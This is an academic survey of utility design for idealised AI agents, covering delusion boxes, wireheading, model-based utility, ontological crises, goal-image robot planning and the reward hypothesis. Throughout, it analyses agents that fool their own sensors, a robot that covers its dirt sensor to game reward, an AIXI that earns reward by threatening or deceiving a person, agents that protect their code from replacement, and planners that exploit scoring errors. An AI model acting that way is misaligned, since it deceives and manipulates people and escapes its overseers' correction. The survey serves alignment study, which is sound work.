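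Ring and Orseau derive the exact equivalence for a special case with two conditions:

- The only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The agent can still see all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, while the box changes the reward it receives.

Under these conditions, an optimal agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the two utility functions are the same. The second condition matters because an agent that had to give up its real observations to use the box might not notice an approaching threat.

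The result depends more on the first condition. If the replacement could be a different program that also kept the box's output at 1, the reward maximiser would lose no reward by being overwritten, but the survival agent would lose all its utility. Ring and Orseau suggest that the result holds more generally "under reasonable circumstances", but in general the reward maximiser only needs something to keep its signal high, and that need not be its own code.

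The other agents are harder to predict. The goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal honestly, if that were less dangerous. The prediction seeker needs information about threats, but gathering it means making prediction errors. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, because it can't choose its actions intelligently without it. But it gains utility only by continuing to learn, which sometimes involves risk.

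The survival agent can also stop exploring too early, as AIXI can. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids death, as it can with shutdown. They define death as the end of all percepts, and prove that for a reward maximiser this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that all rewards are negative, can therefore make an agent that knows its environment seek a certain death it would otherwise avoid. The simpleton's reward of 0 is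 the worst possible outcome on Ring and Orseau's scale, but on a scale from −1 to 0 it would be the most an agent could get from the box, and the agent would be indifferent between using the box forever and dying.

Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true risk. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, one with no danger and one with a 10 per cent chance of death each day. Survival is less likely under the dangerous hypothesis, so each day AIXI survives lowers that hypothesis's weight, to about 11 per cent after 20 days. This would happen even if the danger were real and AIXI had been lucky. AIXI can still expect death from actions it has not taken.

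## Hibbard's agent: utility computed from a learned world model

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents deceive themselves because they measure success by their percepts. Bill Hibbard proposed an agent that instead computes utility from the state of the world, as estimated by a model it learns from its percepts and actions.

### A fixed function of observations

Hibbard was also responding to Daniel Dewey, who described the observation-utility maximiser in 2011. This agent takes the action a with the highest value of

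Σ P(h | a) · U(h),

summed over the histories h that could follow. Experience changes the agent's predictions but never changes its utility function U. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker is one example, and so is the cleaning robot that valued reports of "no dirt" and covered its sensor.

The function can also depend on the agent's actions. Dewey pointed out that such a function can describe any agent, using the same construction as the twitching robot's utility function. Some U would therefore make the robot clean properly, but it would be too complicated to write by hand. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes a way for the agent to work out for itself when a report is misleading.

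Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and that belief makes him content. When he watches a film, he sees and hears things that aren't happening, but his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

### Two steps from history to utility

The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h:

λ(h) = arg max(q) P(h | q) · 2^−ℓ(q).

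P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The second factor favours short programs, as in Solomonoff's prior. AIXI keeps every program that fits the history, while Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one, q₀. Hibbard's programs can make random choices, so a single program can describe a noisy world.

Suppose the observations so far are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 assigns them a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that simulates a fair coin assigns them 0.125. If the first program is two bits longer, its prior weight is a quarter of the coin program's, so the agent chooses the coin program. After ten observations, eight of them 1s, the first program assigns the history 6.9 times the probability that the coin program does, so the agent switches to the first program.

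A program also has internal states that the agent never observes directly, such as whether the floor is clean. In the second step, the agent averages utility over the possible sequences z of these states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u₀(h, z).

Here u₀ is the utility of a single sequence. If the cleaning robot gives a clean floor a utility of 1 and a reliable, uncovered sensor reports "no dirt", u(h) is 1. If the robot covered the sensor and waited, u(h) is 0 after the same report, because the model implies that the floor is dirty. If it cleaned with the sensor covered, u(h) is 0.9. The three histories end with the same observation but have different utilities because they contain different actions.

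No known algorithm always finds the best program. Hibbard suggests searching a finite set, such as the programs whose length in bits is at most the number of steps in the history, or settling for a good program found by a standard learning algorithm. Either approach makes the utility computable, but a full search after 100 steps could cover 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. The agent also has to plan over possible futures, as AIXI does.

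### Two agents that decline the delusion box

Hibbard's first example environment has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step according to these rules:

- s becomes "exactly one of r and v is true" with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent observes the variables s and v, unless it uses a delusion box to replace what it sees with values it chooses. At each step it also guesses a value, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The designers don't tell the agent that this variable exists.

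The agent spends a training period learning the rules. It sees s and v go through a cycle of seven pairs, with an occasional disruption. In this cycle, "true, false" comes before "false, false" at one point and before "true, true" at another, so the next pair can't depend only on the current one. If the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes without losing its place. Something outside the agent must therefore store the position in the cycle, and the simplest explanation is a third variable. Hibbard checked 1,458 simple candidates by computer, and only this set of rules reproduced the cycle.

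After training, the agent can guess r correctly every time, because r always equals the value of s that it saw one step earlier. If it uses the box for a single step, it misses one value of s and has to predict it, so its next guess is right with probability 0.99. If it leaves the box on, the errors accumulate. After 70 steps its guesses are right about 72 per cent of the time, and eventually they are no better than chance. The box therefore lowers the agent's expected utility, so the agent leaves it off.

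The prediction seeker guessed its own percepts, but Hibbard's agent guesses a variable in the environment. The delusion box can hide this variable from the agent but can't change it.

In the second example, utility depends on a variable the agent can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. The agent can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, the average would fall to 0.5.

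This second agent, however, only needs to look once after each change. It would already know the answer on the other three steps, so it would lose nothing by using the box then. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations. His agents have no motive to deceive themselves, but they protect their observations only when those observations help them choose better actions.

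Hibbard proves that the first agent will leave the box off once it has learned the right model. He acknowledges that the paper offers examples and does not prove that any broad class of such agents will avoid self-delusion.

### Rewriting the utility function

An agent that won't falsify its observations might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent won't do this if it discounts future utility at a constant rate, the environment can't read or change its program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every possible replacement by its present utility function, and its present policy already chooses the best available actions by that standard.

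*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three ways an agent can judge a change to its own utility function. Suppose a cleaning robot expects a utility of 0.6 a day from cleaning, and could switch to a function that always gives 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the new function, so it expects 1 a day and switches. A "realistic" agent predicts that it would stop cleaning after the switch, and declines because its present function gives a dirty floor low utility. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but doesn't realise that the switch would change its behaviour, so it might switch by accident. Hibbard's agent is equivalent to the realistic one.

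### Specifying things that the model doesn't contain yet

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they don't know which variables the model will contain. Instead of referring to a particular variable, they write a specification, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for something in its model that matches.

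*Model-based Utility Functions* distinguishes three situations by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program both the model and the utility function in advance. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a utility function over its contents. The physical world is in between, because designers know that it contains people, buildings and money, but not how an agent's model will represent them. They could specify a person by name, address and photographs, and assign a utility of 1 when that person is healthy.

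Hibbard argues that an unknown environment causes just as much trouble for other designs. A goal seeker's designers would have to know which observations to ask for. A reward maximiser's designers assume that the environment contains something that accurately rewards the right behaviour, even though their design seems to require no knowledge of the environment.

A specification may match nothing in the model, or it may match several things. If it matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning until it finds a match. Hibbard leaves the matching to algorithms for recognising people and objects, and does not discuss how they would work.

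Matching the specification to the wrong variable in the model could bring back the original problem. Suppose the robot's designers specify "whatever the dirt sensor responds to". A simple model might have one variable for the state of the floor. A more detailed model might also have one for the light that reaches the lens, which fits the specification at least as well. If the specification were matched to the light variable, the robot would again have a reason to cover its sensor. Its utility would depend on its world model in both cases, so using a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the utility depends on the right part of the world.

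The model can also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in ways much simpler than wireheading.

### When the model's concepts change

A utility function that correctly matches the agent's model may stop matching if the agent replaces that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to those atoms, and the function would then no longer determine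 which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its account of what exists.

His solution is to translate each new state into the old states it most resembles. If φ(o | n) is the probability that new state n corresponds to old state o, the new utility function is

U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) · U(o),

summed over the old states. To find φ, the method also needs a translation in the other direction. It takes a state in one model, translates it into the other, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the first model predicts directly, and both models should predict similar observations. A search program adjusts the two translations to make the total disagreement as small as possible.

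De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the locations in between look the same. It then discovers that there are five locations. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other location had 0. If the agent's goal had been the third of the four locations, the fourth of the five would have had a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

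The method works only if both models have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs the two models to have a similar structure, which is true of the corridors but may not be true of classical and quantum physics.

If the translation goes badly wrong, the consequences depend on which states the new function assigns high utility. An agent that can no longer affect its utility may do nothing useful, or it may try very hard in case some action still makes a difference. If strange but achievable states have high utility, the agent will pursue them as competently as it pursued the old goal. Small errors may be the hardest for people to notice, because the agent still appears to be doing what they wanted.

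The agent could avoid translation by keeping its original concepts and using them to describe every new discovery. Its utility function would still apply, but might no longer refer to what the designers had in mind. Reward maximisers don't have this problem, because a reward is the same number whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises in this way, but he finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate its reward.

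### Learning the utility function

Some AI researchers conclude that nobody will be able to write a utility function for a complex goal in the real world. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. If the function takes observations as input, the machine gets credit only for paperclips it can see, so it does best by staring at them. If the function takes the machine's internal state as input, paperclips it can't see also count. But the designer then has to know how a very advanced system will represent paperclips, and the function has to keep working whenever that representation changes. Chess avoids both difficulties because its rules and winning positions are known and never change.

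On this view, the agent has to learn its utility function, for example by training a neural network on situations that people have scored. The designers no longer need to understand the agent's internal state, but the network will make mistakes in situations unlike its training examples. A planner makes these mistakes more serious because it searches for the highest score. Suppose the network wrongly gives an excellent score to one plan in 1,000. A planner that compares 10 random plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while a planner that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it. Errors in the world model can mislead a planner in the same way, even if the utility function is perfect.

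The researchers who make this argument also see some reasons for reassurance. People can correct a learned utility function by giving it more examples. If the agent learns its world model with similar methods, the two may become reliable together. A planner that exploits errors in the utility function might behave erratically, which would limit how effectively it could pursue a harmful goal.

Critics reply that the last point doesn't follow, because an agent that maximises a mistaken utility function can act just as coherently as one that maximises the intended function. For example, training might produce a utility function that depends on the sensor reading instead of the state of the floor. The agent would then competently do whatever kept the reading high, like the observation-utility maximiser.

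Designers can also limit how hard the planner searches. The agent could pick at random from the best 1 per cent of plans that a trusted policy might produce, instead of taking the plan with the best score. If the network overrates one in 1,000 of the policy's plans, the agent has at most a 10 per cent chance of choosing a bad one. It also loses some performance, because it usually passes over the best plan.

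Dewey proposed an agent that remains uncertain about its utility function. It considers several functions, learns from evidence how probable each one is, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the cleaning robot isn't sure whether its designers want the floor to be clean or only to look clean. Hiding the dust is certain to work if they only want it to look clean but is worthless otherwise, while cleaning works nine times in ten in either case. The robot will clean unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that only appearances matter. This protection requires a suitable function among the candidates. The designers must also decide what counts as evidence about the right function, so they still need a specification.

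### A robot that plans towards a photograph

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from Meta that controls a robot arm by planning in a learned world model. It was trained in two stages, neither of which used a reward. The first used more than a million hours of internet video to train an encoder, which turns each camera frame into 360,448 numbers. The second used less than 62 hours of video of robot arms to train a predictor, which estimates how those numbers will change when the arm moves.

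To set a task, an operator supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph as z* and looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z*‖₁.

Here z is the encoding of the current frame, s is the position of the arm and gripper, and P is the predicted encoding after the actions. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The planner tries 800 random movements, draws new ones similar to the best, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm makes one movement, then the system takes a new frame and plans again.

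Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, running ten trials of each task in each one. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
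| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each movement took 16 seconds to plan on one graphics card, so planning the 18 movements of a pick-and-place task took nearly five minutes. A planner that used Cosmos, a video-generation model, needed four minutes per movement even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

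These times are for planning only one movement ahead. Assran and colleagues explain that errors accumulate over longer predictions and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system two extra photographs of intermediate stages. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

Replanning makes the result more predictable than the individual movements. In one test, the system gave its best score to a movement that went in the right direction but only about half as far as necessary. The arm still came within 4 centimetres of its target in every reaching test, because the system corrected its course after each movement.

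### The world or its image

V-JEPA 2-AC has a learned world model, but its goal is an encoded camera image. If the goal image shows a closed drawer, a closed drawer with a cup inside gets the same score as an empty one. In principle, holding a picture of the finished task in front of the lens would score as well as finishing the task. In this respect the system is closer to Dewey's agent than to Hibbard's, which would use its model to infer what was in the drawer or in front of the lens. The trials can't distinguish the two designs, because the arm had no way to fool the camera.

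Training favours encodings that keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out details such as the position of each blade of grass. The distance between two encodings can therefore reflect how far an object has to move, but it can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) tested two planners of this general type with colours they had not seen in training, and they succeeded 4.2 and 13.4 per cent of the time. With familiar colours, the better of the two had reached 77.2 per cent. The change of colour may have disrupted the predictions as well as the goal.

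*Slot-JEPA* (2026) separates these two sources of error by calculating the distance to the goal from real camera frames instead of predicted ones. Distances calculated with V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder, matched the gripper's real distance from its target less closely than those calculated with Slot-JEPA, which represents a scene as separate objects. Slot-JEPA completed 86.1 per cent of tasks and V-JEPA 2.1 completed 35.2 per cent. A better predictor raised V-JEPA 2.1's figure to 58.3 per cent with the same encoding and distance measure, so poor predictions explain only part of the gap.

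Similarity to the goal image is a particularly poor guide when the robot has to take a detour. In one task from *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), the arm has to move a cup out of the way before it can open a drawer. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, even after further training on the same type of arm. A planner that had learned from practice which intermediate goals it could reach moved the cup first and succeeded in 12. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also used more than one level of planning. Given only a photograph of the final result, its robot placed a cup in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent.

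More computation does not always help. When the planner in *LeWAM* (2026) was tested on a task called Push-T, its success rate stopped rising after five rounds of refinement, and comparing more than eight plans brought no consistent improvement. The extra search didn't make the results collapse either, as it might have if the planner had mainly been choosing plans that looked good only because of errors in its model. In a separate test on the same task, the planner reached 94.7 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 43.3 per cent of those 100 steps away.

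*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the distance between encodings with a learned score. Using this score, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 tasks from a goal photograph, compared with 60 using the distance, and each plan took 1.2 seconds. With a typed instruction instead of a photograph, the arm completed 94. A typed instruction is closer to the specifications Hibbard had in mind, because it can name an object without showing a particular view of it. But the system still measures progress from camera images, so a convincing false image could make that measurement wrong.

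## AIXI with a utility function in place of reward

Two designs proposed on an online forum in 2012 keep AIXI's planning method and, unlike Hibbard's agent, its whole mixture of programs. They replace only the sum of rewards.

### Utility over histories

Suppose AIXI receives a reward whenever a person called Bob presses a button. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, points out that the agent could earn this reward by helping Bob, but also by threatening him, deceiving him or getting someone else to take his place. Heinisch's alternative is to give the agent a utility function u over its whole history:

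aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^−ℓ(q).

The only change to AIXI's formula is that u replaces [rₜ + … + rₘ]. (U is still the universal machine.) Percepts no longer need to contain rewards. If they do, u can be their sum, which gives ordinary AIXI again. Heinisch considers u safer than rewards but harder to provide, because the designers must know it before the agent starts.

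This agent has no built-in interest in Bob's button. Like Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, however, it still judges success only by what it does and perceives.

### Utility over programs

A reply to Heinisch in December 2012 suggested a different input for the utility function. In AIXI's model, the program that runs the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including events the agent never perceives. The utility function can therefore take the program and the actions:

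aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) u(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^−ℓ(q).

Here u has moved inside the last sum. All the programs in that sum produce the same percepts, so a utility over histories gives them all the same value, but a utility over programs can give them different values.

For example, a robot can blow dust into a vent without using energy, or carry it outdoors, which uses 0.1 units of energy. Two programs fit its history. In the 3-bit program, which has a weight of 0.8, the vent leads outdoors. In the 5-bit program, which has a weight of 0.2, the vent leads to a sealed space inside the building that the robot will never see. The robot's sensor will report "no dirt" in every case. If utility counts reports of "no dirt", the vent is worth 1 and carrying is worth 0.9, so the robot uses the vent. If utility counts dust that has left the building, the vent is worth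 0.8 and carrying is still worth 0.9, so the robot carries the dust outdoors.

A utility over histories could produce the same choice by assigning 0.8 to the history in which the robot uses the vent. In general, it could assign each history the average of u(q, a₁…aₘ) over the programs consistent with it, weighted by 2^−ℓ(q). The two designs can therefore express the same preferences between actions. But the 0.8 comes from the universal prior, and in general no program can compute such averages exactly. The designers can refer to the dust itself only if they define utility over programs.

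The designers still have to define the utility function u for every possible program. One program might store the dust as a single number, another might track every grain, and a third might contain a delusion box that shows the robot a false picture of the room. The robot will decline the box only if u distinguishes the programs in which the picture is false. The designers therefore need a rule that works in every program, whereas Hibbard's had to find the right variable in one learned model. The agent does avoid ontological crises, because its utility function already covers every computable account of the world.

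That advantage disappears if no program in the mixture describes the real world, for example because the world contains another AIXI. The mixture may still predict percepts well, but the agent never applies u to the true state of the world. Programs keep their weight if they predict percepts correctly, even if they are wrong about where the dust went.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) returned to utility over histories and worked out the mathematics. They wanted a version of AIXI whose goals a user could specify, since ordinary AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it.

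The main difficulty in giving AIXI a utility function comes from programs that stop producing percepts. No algorithm can remove all such programs from AIXI's mixture, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the agent needs an interpretation of the missing 0.1 before it can calculate an expected utility.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10 per cent of probability as the agent's chance of dying. On this interpretation, the utility function must also give a value to histories that end.

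The other interpretation is that the missing probability represents the agent's ignorance of what will happen. A program that stops has failed to make a prediction, rather than predicted the end of the world. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

To calculate with ignorance, they replace the single incomplete distribution with a credal set, which is a set of complete probability distributions. It contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the incomplete one does. The agent then judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives this worst case directly. For utilities that are never negative, it is

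∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

taken over all levels b from 0 upwards, where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis guarantees for a utility of at least b.

Suppose a hypothesis gives a 50 per cent chance of a history worth 0.8 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 0.2, and leaves the other 20 per cent unassigned. No possible history is worth less than 0.1. A utility of at least 0.1 is certain, a utility of at least 0.2 has a guaranteed probability of 0.8, and a utility of at least 0.8 has one of 0.5. The integral is therefore

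0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.48.

Giving the unassigned 20 per cent to the worst possible history leads to the same result, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 is also 0.48.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with an environment that has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on).

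An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If stopping means death, an agent that always takes action 2 expects

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

The first term is a reward of 2 multiplied by a weight of 1/2 and a probability of 1/2. Each later term is a quarter of the one before, because the weight and the chance of still being alive both halve. The agent therefore chooses action 1.

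If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which is a reward of 1 at every step because the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. Stopping occurs at the first step with probability 1/2, when all future rewards of 1 are together worth 1. It occurs at the second step with probability 1/4, when they are worth 1/2. The contributions from all steps add up to another 2/3, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

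A third option is to normalise the probabilities, as in joint AIXI, so that the agent ignores any program that has stopped. It then expects a reward of 2 at every step.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

To predict the agent's choice, an observer needs to know how it treats the gap, as well as its rewards, beliefs and discounting. Under the ignorance interpretation, the choice can also depend on the list of possible rewards. If the designers add 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives no reward and the value of action 2 falls back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance interpretations always give the same values when the smallest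 possible reward is 0, as in the standard case of rewards between 0 and 1.

They also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. An agent could reasonably use some other rule for choosing among the distributions in the set, or a better method of normalising.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If an agent can't die, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change its choices, because every policy gains the same amount. It can change the choices of an agent that treats missing probability as death. Martin and colleagues explain that death has an implicit reward of 0, which stays the same when the other rewards change.

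In the perilous environment, subtracting 0.75 from every reward leaves 0.25 for action 1 and 1.25 for action 2. Always taking action 1 is now worth 0.25, and always taking action 2 is worth a third of 1.25, or about 0.42. The agent switches to action 2, which will probably kill it soon, although all its rewards are still positive.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards, which can make death attractive to an agent, as a safety mechanism. The agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, and the designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden threshold that it might evade. But they note that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that it would be a significant challenge to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

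The effect depends on treating missing probability as death. Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 0.75 also lowers the reward in the worst continuation, so both values in the table fall by 0.75 and the agent still prefers action 2. This agent gives an action that is certain to end all predictions the lowest value any continuation could have, so it never strictly prefers that action, whatever the sign of the rewards. Under the death interpretation, designers could get a similar result by modelling death as an explicit state and choosing its reward.

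Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's growing confidence in its own survival applies only to the actions it takes. An AIXI that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about the fall and can go on believing that jumping would be fatal. It becomes sure that it is immortal only if it takes risks and survives them.

### When there is no best policy

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can press a button at any step. Pressing it for the first time at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, nothing else gives any reward, and there is no discounting. Pressing first at step 10 gives 0.9, and at step 100 gives 0.99. Whichever step the agent plans to press at, waiting one more step would be better. If it decides to wait at every step, it gets 0.

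An observer who expected a capable maximiser to achieve a utility close to 1 would be completely wrong. Hutter's example of an agent that works forever to earn a longer holiday, and so never takes one, fails in the same way.

To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The button's utility function breaks this rule. An agent that waits a million steps and then presses gets almost 1, while one that never presses gets 0, although their first million steps are identical. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because later steps can change the total only slightly.

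Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous. The designers could make the button's utility function continuous by assigning waiting forever a value of 1, but then the best policy would be to never press. Or they could accept any policy within 0.01 of the upper limit, such as pressing at step 100. The agent would have to commit to this plan, because at step 100 it would again do better to wait.

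A continuous utility function guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but an optimal policy can also exist without continuity. Suppose the goal is to press the button at least once. The utility function isn't continuous, because however long the agent has waited, it could still press the button later. But pressing it immediately is an optimal policy.

### Computing the value

With a general utility function, the value of a policy can still be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the value. The universal prior is also lower semicomputable, which is a stronger property than limit computability.

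Wyeth and Hutter prove the result for the Choquet integral, under these conditions:

- The utility function is continuous, never negative and itself lower semicomputable.
- The probabilities that the environment and the policy together give to each history are lower semicomputable.

The value of the best policy is lower semicomputable too, as long as the environment is.

The ignorance interpretation treats a program that hasn't yet produced its next percept as if the worst will happen, so the estimate can only stay the same or rise if the percept arrives. The death interpretation treats the same program as a death worth 0. If some rewards are negative, a late percept can then bring a loss and lower the estimate, so the result does not hold in general.

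This doesn't make the agent any easier to run. Nearly optimal versions of AIXI were already limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter say that their result doesn't directly improve on this. Their result may still help prove that AIXItl, the version with limits on program length and computing time, approaches AIXI as those limits increase.

Their utility functions still take only actions and percepts as input, so the robot with the vent would have the same problem as before unless its designers could somehow build the 0.8 into the function. The motive to use a delusion box also remains.

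### Unbounded utility

The expected utility of a policy can also be undefined. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility for every paperclip reported to it, with no upper limit. A 100-bit program might fit the whole history so far and then report 10⁴⁰ paperclips. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it adds about 8 billion to the expected utility of whatever the agent does.

Longer programs have less weight, but they can output far larger paperclip counts. The weights shrink at a computable rate, while the largest number that a program of n bits can print eventually outgrows every computable function of n. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) uses this fact to show that infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum have absolute value at least 1, so the sum can't converge. In the paper's simplified setting, a computable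 utility function has well-defined expected values if and only if it is bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly. If its utility is computable, depends only on percepts and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If there is no lower limit either, it is always undefined. The agent then has no way to rank its policies. More experience doesn't help, because some programs will always match everything the agent has seen and then produce an enormous utility.

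De Blanc considers several ways to make expected utility converge. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function. If n paperclips are worth n/(n + 1,000), no number of them is worth more than 1, and the 100-bit program adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to the expected utility. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. A utility function that isn't determined by percepts falls outside the theorem, but its expected value might still fail to converge. Some uncomputable utility functions have expected values that converge even though the functions are unbounded.

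The continuity condition also solves the problem. With finitely many actions and percepts at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded.

Heinisch notes that expected utility is always finite if the agent plans a finite number of steps ahead and has finitely many possible percepts, since this allows only finitely many histories. For agents without these limits, Heinisch suggests calculating with the Levi-Civita numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. One person told Heinisch that every moment of not being alive had infinite negative utility for him, so he would accept any finite amount of suffering to stay alive.

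### When a goal can be written as a reward

A sum of rewards is one kind of utility function, and many researchers have asked whether it can describe every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a goal is just a desired way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that designers who know which action they want in each state can give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But this reward only describes a policy they already have, like the utility function for the twitching robot.

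If a goal is instead a set of preferences between possible futures, the hypothesis needs several conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to identify all of them. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
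- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions give a utility function over whole futures. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to turn it into a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step. Under this condition, adding the same first step to two futures must multiply the difference between their values by that step's discount factor.

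*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude some goals people might want to give an agent. A designer might consider two outcomes impossible to compare, or want a robot never to accept any risk to a person for a cleaner floor. The man who put survival above everything also breaks the fourth condition, because he would refuse any gamble that included death.

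Other goals fail only the condition about time. Suppose a robot must keep a floor clean on all three days of an inspection, where success is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0. A clean third day is worth 1 more than a dirty one if the first two days were clean, but it makes no difference if the first day was dirty. A reward that depends only on the third day's floor cannot fit both cases. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* adds a second signal that multiplies the value of everything that comes later, so a dirty day can multiply the value of the remaining days by 0.

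*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single reward assigned step by step can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or goals about what is possible.

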